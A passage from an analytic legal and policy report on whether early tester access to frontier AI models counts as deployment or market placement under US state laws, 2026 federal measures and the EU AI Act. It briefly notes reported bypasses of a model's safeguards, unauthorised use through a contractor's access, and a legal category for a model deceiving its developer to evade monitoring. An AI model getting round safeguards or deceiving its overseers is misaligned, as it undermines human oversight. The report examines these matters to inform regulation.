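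Estimating the total number of uses from this minimum is much harder. Five credible traces of a model would probably mean about 50 uses if one use in ten leaves a trace that someone notices, but about 5,000 if one in 1,000 does. There is no good estimate of that fraction, and it surely varies by user. PSI wanted attention for its theorem, and Mozilla wanted other projects to copy its methods, whereas a criminal with a borrowed login would try to leave no trace.

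An increase in traces doesn't necessarily mean that more people have access. Developers may have relaxed their confidentiality terms, or a launch may have made it fashionable to mention the model. Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. The difference between Meta's 27 variants and Google's 10 mostly reflects how each company used one website before its own releases.

An absence of traces is also weak evidence that a model hasn't been used. One member of the Discord group said it used Mythos Preview to build simple websites. If the group had put those websites online, nobody would have picked them out from the millions of others people now build with AI.

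Know-how is probably the most important thing that testers pass on, and its spread is what public traces show least well. A credit records that somebody used a model, and a fingerprint might show which model wrote a text, but neither can show what people learned from the model or whom they told.

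## Do American laws and federal orders treat tester access as deployment?

Outsiders can learn so little about tester programs from public traces that they mostly depend on what developers choose to disclose. A law could change that by making developers report early access. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act come close, because they require a developer to publish a report when it deploys a new model. Under both laws, a limited release such as Project Glasswing probably counts as deployment, but red-teaming clearly doesn't. The federal measures of 2026 instead depend on who gets access, and hardly at all on what the access is for.

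### What the state laws mean by "deploy"

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), and the law took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which copies much of SB 53, applies from 1 January 2027.

Both laws cover frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, defined as those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Examples include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A smaller specialised model might fall below the computing threshold, in which case neither law would apply to it, however many outsiders used it.

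Under California's definitions, which the legal database Counsel Stack reproduces, a developer deploys a frontier model when it makes the model available to a third party to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. The one exception is making it available "for the primary purpose of developing or evaluating the frontier model." New York adopted the important definitions word for word.

The definition doesn't mention the public, payment, secrecy or the number of users. Giving a single outside customer access therefore counts as deployment, even under a strict confidentiality agreement. The exception also doesn't limit the number of users. A developer that puts an unnamed model on Arena to get a score lets any visitor to the site try it, but could reasonably argue that its main purpose is evaluation.

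The laws also don't specify whose purpose counts. The exception concerns the act of making the model available, which suggests that the developer's purpose in giving access counts. But a developer may want feedback while the tester wants to get work done, and someone has to decide which purpose is primary.

### Four kinds of tester

The exception most clearly covers contracted red-teamers, even those given a version without safeguards, because their access is plainly for evaluation. It depends only on the purpose of the access, so it can cover some of the riskiest access outsiders get but not a bank's use of a well-guarded model for paperwork.

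A government agency that only evaluates a model is an equally clear case, but governments also want to use these models. In a memorandum of 5 June 2026, the president told American security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). An agency that uses an unreleased model to defend its own networks is no longer mainly evaluating it. The same agency could also test the model, perhaps through the same account.

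A software company that tries an early version of a model in its product is the hardest case to classify. If the company runs the model on old customer requests for two weeks and sends the developer a list of errors, that looks like evaluation. If it instead pays for the model and uses it in a live product for three months, that looks like deployment, even if it still sends a list of errors.

Many real trials fall in between. A company might try a model to decide whether to buy it, which is a kind of evaluation. But nearly every customer evaluates a product by using it, so if that were enough, the exception would exempt much of what the rule is meant to cover. A court could sensibly consider whether the developer set up the trial to learn about the model, whether the results go back to the developer, and whether the company's own customers already rely on the model's answers. Neither law's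 definition includes these factors, and a court might choose others.

Giving a Glasswing partner access to scan its own code probably counts as deployment. Partners use the model to protect their own software and pay for it once their credits run out, and Anthropic planned no general release that their work could help prepare.

The arrangement would fit the exception only if its primary purpose were to learn about the model, ahead of fixing the software, and that would be hard to reconcile with how Anthropic announced the project. Anthropic could reply that it calls the arrangement a "research preview" and learns a lot from how members use the model, but both points are true of many ordinary products.

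Whether tester access counted as deployment made little practical difference for Glasswing. Anthropic published a system card for Mythos Preview anyway, and under both laws a system card can serve as the required report if it contains the necessary information.

The answer matters more when access isn't public, as with the Anthropic model that the start-up Physical Superintelligence used for its proof. If that was a Mythos model, Anthropic had probably already published what the law requires. If it was a new model with no published report, Anthropic would need to show that it gave the start-up access mainly to develop or evaluate the model. That might well be true, since a famous open problem is a good test, but Anthropic could easily say the same of almost any scientific customer.

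### Who decides?

The developer is the first to decide whether a program counts as evaluation, because it doesn't need anyone's permission. If the state disagrees, the attorney general can sue, and a court would have to interpret "primary purpose". New York's act also has a section on rulemaking, so officials may be able to clarify the phrase before a case reaches court.

New York's penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The act gives private citizens no right to sue. These sums are small for a company that can give away $100 million in model credits, so bad publicity may be the stronger deterrent.

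An attorney general also has to know that a program exists before questioning it. Glasswing was easy to find because Anthropic announced it. A developer that quietly lets ten customers use a new model and calls this evaluation may never have to defend that description.

### What deployment triggers

The main consequence of deployment is that the developer must publish a transparency report. The RAISE Act requires the developer to post it on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. California has a matching requirement.

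Every frontier developer must include a way to contact the company, the model's release date, its languages and types of output, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on its use. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, how far outside evaluators took part, and any other steps it took to follow its safety framework. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

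The public therefore learns about a model sooner if limited releases count as deployment. If Glasswing is deployment, the report was due when the first partners got access, whereas if it were evaluation, Anthropic could have let 200 organisations use the model for months before any report was due.

Most of New York's other duties on large developers don't depend on deployment, as this table shows.

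| Duty under the RAISE Act | Applies before deployment? |
|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report on the model | No |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | Yes |
| Send the state summaries of risk assessments on internal use, normally every three months | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours | Yes |
| Avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes |
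| File a statement of the company's ownership and contacts | Yes |

The last duty applies even to a company that only develops a frontier model in New York. The safety framework must also cover matters that affect testers, including how the developer protects the weights of unreleased models and uses third parties to assess risk.

The act still doesn't clearly cover outside testing. Such testing isn't deployment, so it doesn't trigger a transparency report, and the quarterly summaries may leave it out because it isn't obviously the developer's internal use. The framework has to describe a developer's general approach, but the act doesn't require the developer to list, or even count, who has access to an unreleased model. The closest requirement is a summary of how far outside evaluators took part, which is due only when the developer deploys the model.

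Even if the internal-use summaries covered testers, the public would learn little from them. Developers send them to the state in confidence, and New York and California both exempt them from their public records laws. A New York developer may also redact trade secrets and security details from its published reports, but it must describe and justify the redactions where it can and keep the full version for five years.

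California's whistleblower protections also bar a developer from using a contract to stop certain employees from telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The protections apply to the developer's "covered employees", so they probably don't help a red-teamer from another company who has signed a confidentiality agreement.

### Would the state laws have covered the Mythos Preview incident?

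The Discord group's use of Mythos Preview almost certainly wasn't a "critical safety incident", which is the only kind of incident that these laws require a developer to report. The term has the same four meanings in both states:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
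- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Nothing suggests that the group saw or copied the weights. The laws refer to accessing, modifying or stealing the weights themselves, though someone could argue that using a model is a kind of access to its weights, since the weights produce every answer. Even under that reading, the group would also have needed to hurt somebody.

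The other three meanings don't fit either. There was no catastrophe and no loss of control. The last meaning covers only deception by the model, and in this case people did the deceiving.

The injury requirement means that even the theft of a model's full weights is not, by itself, a critical safety incident. If an intruder had copied the weights of Mythos Preview and put them on a public website, the theft would not meet the first definition until somebody was hurt, and a plain theft would not meet any of the other three. By the time somebody was hurt, there might be thousands of copies.

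Legislators may have wanted to avoid a flood of minor reports, which is a fair aim, because a regulator notified of every shared password will soon stop reading the notices. But the theft of a frontier model's weights isn't minor, and the risk from a leaked login is easiest to limit before anyone misuses it.

The incident also doesn't make Anthropic's access program a deployment, because Anthropic didn't make Mythos Preview available to the group, though a contractor apparently did. Under these laws, only a developer can deploy its model, so access that spreads without the developer's consent, however widely, doesn't trigger a transparency report.

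### The federal measures of 2026

The federal government has no equivalent of the state definition. In June 2026 it intervened three times in who could use the newest models, each time in a different way.

| Measure | What it regulates | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | It compels developers to do nothing, but invites them to show models to the government before partners get them | The president's general authority |
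| Commerce Department letter, 12 June | Export or transfer of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, including remote use by foreigners | Export control law |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6, 26 June | OpenAI restricted its own launch | A government request, with no statute cited |

### Thirty days before the partners get it

On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to design a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber abilities. The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days, and the two can choose "trusted partners" together.

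The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be long before the public gets it. If the framework had existed that spring and Anthropic had used the full period for Mythos Preview, the government would have had the model from 8 March, while Apple, Google and the other Glasswing partners waited until 7 April.

The order thus treats giving a model to chosen partners as a release in itself. A rule that covered only public launches would not have applied to Mythos Preview. The word "other" also implies that the government is one of the trusted partners. It would get the model under terms on confidentiality, insider risk and intellectual property, much as any other tester would.

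The order gives no criteria for choosing the rest, as A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* pointed out. The Congressional Research Service gives critical infrastructure companies as an example, which fits the order's stated aim of securing such infrastructure. It is less clear where METR or Apollo Research would fit, because the order doesn't distinguish evaluators from customers. A developer that follows the order literally might have to decide whether sending a checkpoint to METR is a release to a trusted partner.

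Other parts of the order encourage wider access. It directs the Department of Homeland Security to help agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse would make someone responsible for one of the main outputs of security programs, though participation is voluntary for companies.

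The order can't force a developer to do any of this. It states that its section on frontier models doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The Congressional Research Service noted that the framework will have gaps if big developers decline to join.

Agencies finished the framework in August, but the White House still hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A month later, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, reported that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers, who has access to the framework itself, or whether it stops a developer from sharing models with foreign governments.

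The last question matters for testing because the UK AI Security Institute is one of the most experienced evaluators of unreleased models. If the framework makes an American developer wait before sharing a model abroad, British testers could lose weeks of testing time, and nobody outside the framework would know the reason for the delay.

### When the Commerce Department treated access as an export

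Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used a much stronger tool. On 12 June it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for any export or transfer of the Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreigners at short notice, so it turned the models off for everyone.

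Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave the official reason when he wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story. The immediate cause was a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic thought the weaknesses were minor and common to other models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). More than 100 security researchers objected that the ban was hindering legitimate defensive work.

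Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to a company that it needs a licence for something. It has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, but it had not previously used one to stop every foreigner in the world from using a product.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) gives the fullest account of the letter's legal grounds. The letter relied on a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It also relied on a rule that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a foreign military intelligence service.

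The law firm's analysis raises several problems with these grounds:

- Export law controls technology that people need to develop, produce or use some other item. The letter didn't identify any such item.
- In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, Commerce had said that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands. Those opinions were still on its website.
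- Congress was considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought it lacked the power.
- The rule on military intelligence names particular countries, but the letter applied to all of them.

The point about remote access seems the strongest, because companies had relied on the Commerce Department's published advice for years. It also matters most for tester programs, because most testers use a model remotely. If remote use isn't an export, Commerce needs another legal basis for restricting it.

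If tester access is an export, the tester's purpose is irrelevant. Anthropic would need a licence to give access to a foreign red-teamer, the British institute or a Canadian engineer at a Glasswing partner. It would also need one for a foreign researcher on its own staff, whose work would count as internal use under the state laws, but not for an American doing the same work. Under the state laws, by contrast, a red-teamer's nationality makes no difference and the purpose decides nearly everything.

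Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing in part that it exceeded what the law allows. The lawsuit may have become largely moot when the restriction ended. If so, the question of remote access would stay open until Commerce tries to impose another restriction.

The restriction ended in stages. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted Mythos 5 for approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted the letter, which listed the organisations in an annex. For those few days the government decided who could use a model that Anthropic had until then shared with partners of its own choosing. The exemption didn't extend to Fable 5, the model meant for the general public.

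A third letter, on 30 June, removed the licence requirement for both models, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 on 1 July. According to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company said that Mythos 5 had clearance for American organisations, even though the letter had ended the requirement for everyone. Glasswing had members in more than 15 countries by then, so some foreign members may have had to wait after the formal ban ended.

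In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and report them, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on how it releases current and future models. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Commerce kept the right to bring the licence requirement back if Anthropic breaks these promises or circumstances change.

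These promises might cover incidents like the Discord one, which the state laws don't cover. Strangers using a restricted model are a security risk even if they do nothing harmful with it. But the duty applies to only one company and depends on a threat whose legal basis is doubtful. The public also can't check whether Anthropic has reported anything.

### The approved customers of GPT-5.6

On the same day as the second letter, OpenAI gave about 20 organisations access to GPT-5.6. The Next Web (2026) called this the first time an American company had launched a frontier model under a government-managed access list. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the model's abilities beforehand, and was starting with a small group at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The government agreed to a broad launch on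 8 July.

No published order required OpenAI to do this, so it apparently could have legally refused. OpenAI said it had been asked, and called the move a "short-term step" while the two sides worked out the framework under the executive order.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), also by Conner, argues that OpenAI couldn't have refused in practice. The Center is a left-leaning advocacy group and a harsh critic of the president. The paper says the government had just forced OpenAI's closest rival to switch off its best models, so OpenAI knew what might happen if it refused. It concludes that such a program is voluntary "in name only", and that the president has gained control over releases without Congress passing a law to grant it.

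Others have agreed. A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), argued when the order appeared that it would create involuntary preapproval, and wrote on 26 June that events had proved this right. An AI executive quoted anonymously by Politico compared the result to European-style licensing.

The timing supports them, since OpenAI changed its launch plans two weeks after the letter to Anthropic and waited for a go-ahead before opening the model to everyone. But the evidence doesn't show an explicit threat, and OpenAI had its own reasons to cooperate, such as keeping a good relationship with a large customer. "Licensing system" may also suggest more order than there was. A licence normally comes with published criteria, a decision and a way to appeal, and OpenAI's customers had none of these.

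Under SB 53, the release to the 20 customers was probably deployment. OpenAI had been ready to launch to everyone and kept the group small because the government asked it to, so the two weeks look like the start of a release, with a delay for most customers. The exception probably doesn't apply, even though OpenAI treated the interval as a testing period. If it was deployment, OpenAI would have owed California a transparency report by 26 June, before the public launch in July.

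OpenAI gave the government, but not the public, the names of its partners. Conner's article describes how an administration could abuse such a list, such as by approving one political party as a trusted partner before an election but not the other. There is no sign that this has happened. But early access to a model that finds software flaws is valuable, and a company that didn't get it has no obvious way to find out whether it was considered, let alone challenge the decision.

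Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that presidents may need the power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. Conner asks Congress to write that power into law, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president.

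## Does European Union law treat tester access as placing a model on the market?

The European Union's AI Act has no exception for evaluation like the one in the American state laws. A developer's duties depend on whether it has placed the model on the market. Before then, the Act mostly doesn't regulate research and testing. Afterwards, the developer has a long list of duties, whatever its customers use the model for. A paid preview for companies in the Union probably counts as placing the model on the market, while red-teaming an unfinished model probably doesn't. But the European Commission, which enforces these rules, doesn't appear to have published a decision on any tester program, including Anthropic's, which it spent months discussing in 2026.

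### Three legal triggers

The Act covers both general-purpose AI models and AI systems, which are the products that companies build around models, such as chatbots and coding agents. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the three acts that matter most:

- making a model or system available on the market, which means supplying it, as part of a commercial activity, for others to use or distribute in the Union, whether or not they pay
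- placing it on the market, which means making it available there for the first time
- putting a system into service, which means supplying it to a user for first use, or for one's own use in the Union, for its intended purpose

"Putting into service" applies only to systems, which matters when a developer uses its own model. The Act also uses "deployer" in an unusual sense, to mean the person or organisation that uses a system at work. If a bank scans its code with Mythos, the bank is the deployer and Anthropic is the "provider".

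The Act doesn't define commercial activity, but the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules (Official Journal of the European Union, 2022), interprets it as providing goods "in a business related context". A loan or a gift can count, so it would make no difference that Glasswing's credits are free. No physical handover is needed either.

The Blue Guide deals mainly with physical goods, so it fits AI models imperfectly. A manufacturer places each washing machine on the market separately, but a developer serves all its customers from one model. The developer presumably places that model on the market only once, when it supplies its first European customer.

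Anonymous tests raise a separate problem because the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market "under its own name or trademark". A developer that puts an unnamed model on Arena or OpenRouter could argue that it doesn't meet this definition. The wording allows that argument, but a court would probably be unsympathetic, since accepting it would reward developers for hiding who they are.

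According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer that places a model on the market must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses systemic risk, meaning risk on the scale of the whole Union, the developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York.

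The duty to notify the Commission can start much earlier. A developer must do so within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, and Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025) points out that the developer may learn this before training ends. The Commission may therefore know about a model long before any outsider tries it. But the notice covers the model's size and abilities, and wouldn't necessarily name the testers.

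### What the research exclusions cover

Article 2(6), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, exempts models and systems developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption helps few testers because it depends on the model's purpose, and a commercial model's purpose doesn't change when a scientist experiments on it.

Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts any research, testing or development activity on a model before the developer places it on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. A developer can presumably therefore send an early checkpoint to a biologist in Berlin without taking on a provider's duties.

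But this exclusion ends when the model is placed on the market, so it can't determine whether a particular program counts as market placement. Unlike California's exception, it also doesn't apply separately to each user. If a developer has already supplied the model commercially to one company in the Union, the model remains on the market even if the developer calls the next user a tester.

The Blue Guide doesn't treat a transfer for testing or validating "pre-production units considered still in the stage of manufacture" as placing a product on the market. A checkpoint from the middle of training fits that description well. A final launch candidate fits less well, though the developer may still be checking it. A model that companies have used on their own software for months hardly fits at all, even if it is called a "preview".

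Tests on real work are harder to exempt because Article 2(8) doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains. The Act has separate rules for such tests, which can take place, for instance, in a regulatory sandbox (a trial that a public authority supervises). A temporary test that meets the conditions in those rules doesn't count as market placement.

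But the definition of these tests mentions only systems. A software company that tries an unreleased model on live customer requests might be able to exempt its own product this way. It is unclear whether the exemption would also help the developer that supplied the model.

### The Commission's examples

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the obligations began to apply. The guidelines list nine examples of placing a model on the market. Most describe a model first becoming available in the Union through a particular channel, such as an API, a cloud service, a download, a phone app, a chatbot on a website, or a copy on the customer's own computers. Glasswing members reach Mythos Preview directly or through cloud services, so their access closely matches these examples.

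None of the examples exempts previews or requires a minimum number of customers, so the API example would cover even a single business customer.

In the ninth example, a developer can place a model on the market without giving outsiders access to it, by using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. A developer that used an unreleased model to screen its customers' requests for misuse would probably meet this condition.

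The guidelines aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so a developer that disagrees would have to be ready to argue the point in court.

### A free test, a paid preview and production use

Applied to tester programs, the definitions and examples suggest these answers:

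| Arrangement | Users in the Union | All users elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Free red-teaming of an unfinished model | Probably not market placement | No |
| Free public trial of a nearly finished model | Probably | No |
| Paid preview for a company's own work | Almost certainly | No |
| A partner builds the model into its product | Yes | Yes, once the product goes on sale in the Union |

It doesn't matter that access is free in some cases. A red-teamer provides a service to the developer, whereas a visitor to a public website gets to use a model. A developer might still argue that an anonymous trial on Arena is testing. This argument would be stronger there than on OpenRouter, where customers can pick the model and use it for work.

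A paid preview is much easier to classify as placing a model on the market. When a Glasswing member in the Union pays by the token to search its own code, it gets the model for use, in a business context, through a route on the Commission's list. Companies were already relying on Mythos Preview to protect important software, which would weaken any argument from Anthropic that the model was still in development.

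The user's location usually matters, but the developer's doesn't. Under the Blue Guide, an online offer counts as made on the Union market only if the seller directs its business there, for example by accepting payment from European customers. A website that people in the Union can open isn't enough by itself. An American engineer who logs in from a hotel in Rome would probably not bring a model onto the Union market. A Glasswing partner with fifty engineers in Dublin would be a harder case, particularly if the contract is with its American parent company.

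A model can also enter the Union market as part of another company's product. If an American partner builds an unreleased model into its software and sells that software in Germany, the European Commission treats the model as being on the Union market from then on and normally holds the model's developer responsible. If the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded the Union market beforehand, which a contract clause can do, the partner takes on the duties instead.

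Security patches are different because they contain the model's output rather than the model itself. If Mythos writes a patch in California, people in the Union can install it without the model entering the Union market. The Act does apply to some foreign *systems* whose output people use in the Union, but it has no equivalent rule for models.

### Does a developer's own use count?

A developer's staff normally use a new model before outsiders do. If this internal use already brings the model under the Act, the status of testers hardly matters, because the duties would begin before testers got access. In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), who works at Apollo Research, makes the case that internal use does bring a model under the Act, but accepts that the question is open.

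The argument starts with the Act's definition of putting an AI system into service, which includes supplying it for the developer's own use. A developer that gives its staff in the Union a system for their work is therefore putting it into service. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as being on the market if its developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Models are most useful to a company's staff inside systems, such as agents that can edit code and run experiments, so the Act would cover most internal use in the Union.

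Pistillo adds that under the opposite reading, the Act would, strangely, cover internal systems that use weaker, specialised models but not those that use the most capable general ones.

The paper also considers broader ways the Act could apply. "Placing on the market" might include any use in a business context, even by the developer itself. The Act also covers foreign companies if people in the Union use their systems' output, so an American lab might come under it by sending an internal system's research results to colleagues in Paris.

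This broad reading goes against the ordinary meaning of "placing on the market", since few people would use that phrase for giving a tool to one's own employees. Pistillo admits that it would remove most of the difference between "placing on the market" and "putting into service". The legislators applied "putting into service" to systems but not to models, which looks deliberate.

Recital 97 also weakens the main argument. It states that the duties for models should not apply when a developer uses its own model for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. Pistillo quotes this in a footnote but doesn't directly answer it. The paper also cites the Commission's internal-use example as support, but leaves out the condition that the process must be essential or affect people's rights. With that condition included, the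 example supports only the narrower conclusion that some internal use counts as placing a model on the market, though much of it doesn't.

How much internal use counts as placing a model on the market will depend on how heavily companies rely on their own models. A model that drafts memos is not essential to anything customers buy, but a company would struggle to say the same of an unreleased model that writes most of the code behind a public product. If companies rely more on their models each year, the Commission's condition could cover more internal use without any change in the law.

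Developers might rely on the exclusion for scientific research, which Pistillo reads narrowly by borrowing from European chemicals law. That law distinguishes small experiments, done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, from work on products. On this reading, training a deliberately flawed model to study deception would be scientific research, but making a company's chips run more efficiently would be product development. Pistillo concedes that size is a doubtful test, because the particle collider at CERN is enormous but plainly scientific.

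### The dispute over Mythos

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the duties for general-purpose models had applied for eight months, but the Commission could not yet impose fines. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, had also promised a lenient first year to companies that signed its voluntary Code of Practice, as Anthropic had. It would treat signatories as acting in good faith even if they hadn't yet kept every commitment.

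On 17 April the Commission said it was talking to Anthropic about its models, including cybersecurity models not yet available in the Union. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Code obliged Anthropic to deal with risks from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to RTÉ's *Anthropic talks to EU, including on its cyber security models, Commission says*.

Regnier's remark implies that Anthropic had to manage the risks of Mythos wherever it offered the model. But this obligation came from a voluntary code, and the remark doesn't settle whether Anthropic had placed the model on the market. The Commission described the models as unavailable, which suggests it didn't think Anthropic had placed them on the Union market. However, several of Glasswing's launch partners are multinationals, and it isn't public whether any of their staff in Europe used Mythos Preview.

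European officials also wanted to test the model themselves. According to LaCasse, in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*, Anthropic declined in early May to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. The AI Office's talks with Anthropic had not produced access either. But LaCasse doesn't report that Anthropic ruled out ever letting ENISA test the model.

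OpenAI offered the Commission its own new model with cyber abilities. Thirty members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to the Commission that month calling for ENISA to get access to Mythos. Regnier said the Commission would secure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August.

The AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic would come under the office's jurisdiction from 2 August if it wanted to operate in the Union. Sioli hoped that Anthropic would have taken all the Code's precautions if it released Mythos to the general public. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model could count as placed on the market earlier than that, once a single European customer has access.

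Anthropic agreed in principle in June to give ENISA access. The Commission's enforcement powers, including fines, took effect on 2 August, and in September a spokesperson confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* noted that ENISA had waited five months after the first Mythos announcement but only about a week after OpenAI released Astra. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 the agency had, so outsiders don't know which safeguards were on.

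It is also unclear whether the new powers made any difference. The Next Web presents the case as an early example of Article 55 being applied, but that article sets duties for developers. The Commission's power to demand access to a model is in Article 92, and the reporting doesn't show that the Commission used it. Anthropic had agreed in principle before the enforcement powers began, so the access looks voluntary, though the approaching date may have encouraged the company to agree.

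The Commission apparently never formally decided whether Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 was on the Union market, or from what date. It also didn't establish whether it could have compelled access to a model that Anthropic hadn't offered in the Union. ENISA's testing doesn't settle either question, because an agency that examines a model for risks isn't obviously a customer.

Mythos 5.2, the newest model in the line, may already be on the Union market because it shares its underlying model with the public Fable 5.2. The Commission treats a model as the same model throughout its life, so if Anthropic offers Fable 5.2 in the Union, the underlying model is on the market there, even if no European has ever used the Mythos version. Mythos Preview had no such public version in April.

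### What the Code of Practice requires first

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out how developers of the most capable models can show that they comply with the Act. Following the Code isn't conclusive proof. Before market placement, a company that signs it has three main tasks:

1. It must confirm its safety framework at least two weeks beforehand, and no more than four weeks after notifying the Commission about the model. The AI Office then gets an unredacted copy within five business days.
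2. It must carry out a full risk assessment. It identifies the systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and assesses the risks again.
3. It must send the AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains.

The Code also requires lighter checks throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the developer chooses and justifies. Samwald and colleagues mention user access as one possible trigger, so a developer could run a check each time it admits a new group of testers, but it may choose other triggers.

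In a limited release, the developer must finish all three tasks before the first paying partner in the Union logs in, if that partner's access counts as placing the model on the market. If only a public launch counts, the full assessment can wait until then.

Signatories must also have independent outsiders evaluate the model. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopedia entry, lists two exemptions, one for developers that can show the model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. Because this evaluation is part of the assessment done before a model is placed on the market, the Code in effect requires many developers to let outsiders test an unreleased model.

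The Code calls for evaluation teams to have adequate time and access. In practice, time can be short; METR had only ten business days with Mythos 5.1 before its release. More time and deeper access make an evaluation better, but they also let evaluators learn more about the model and how the developer works.

The Code is stricter about security failures than the American state laws are. BCLP reports that developers must tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. The theft of a model's weights would presumably qualify even if nobody had been hurt. It is less clear whether the Discord group's use of Mythos Preview would qualify, since the group apparently relied on a contractor's valid permission, and Anthropic might not have considered the breach serious.

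The Code's opening principles do little to control the knowledge evaluators take away. They preserve existing confidentiality duties and protect information that developers send to the AI Office. They also call for agreements between developers and outsiders about sharing information, with "proportionate protection of sensitive information". An evaluator who learns an effective way to prompt an unreleased model would therefore be bound mainly by a contract with the developer. The same principles encourage developers to share evaluation methods with one another, which would deliberately spread some of the know-how needed to draw out a model's full capabilities.

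## Do AI companies' own safety frameworks treat tester access as deployment?

A safety framework is a developer's public account of how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to build or release, and what precautions it will take. Twelve companies published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). Most of the promises are voluntary, though California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework. If a company promises to assess a model before "deployment", whether it must finish the assessment before its partners get the model, or only before the public does, depends on what "deployment" means.

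Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI defines "deployment" in its safety framework. OpenAI's wording still covers a limited release to customers fairly clearly, but it leaves out the testing before that release. Anthropic has rules for public models and for internal ones, but a model that only partners can use fits neither set very well.

### Anthropic's gap between public and internal

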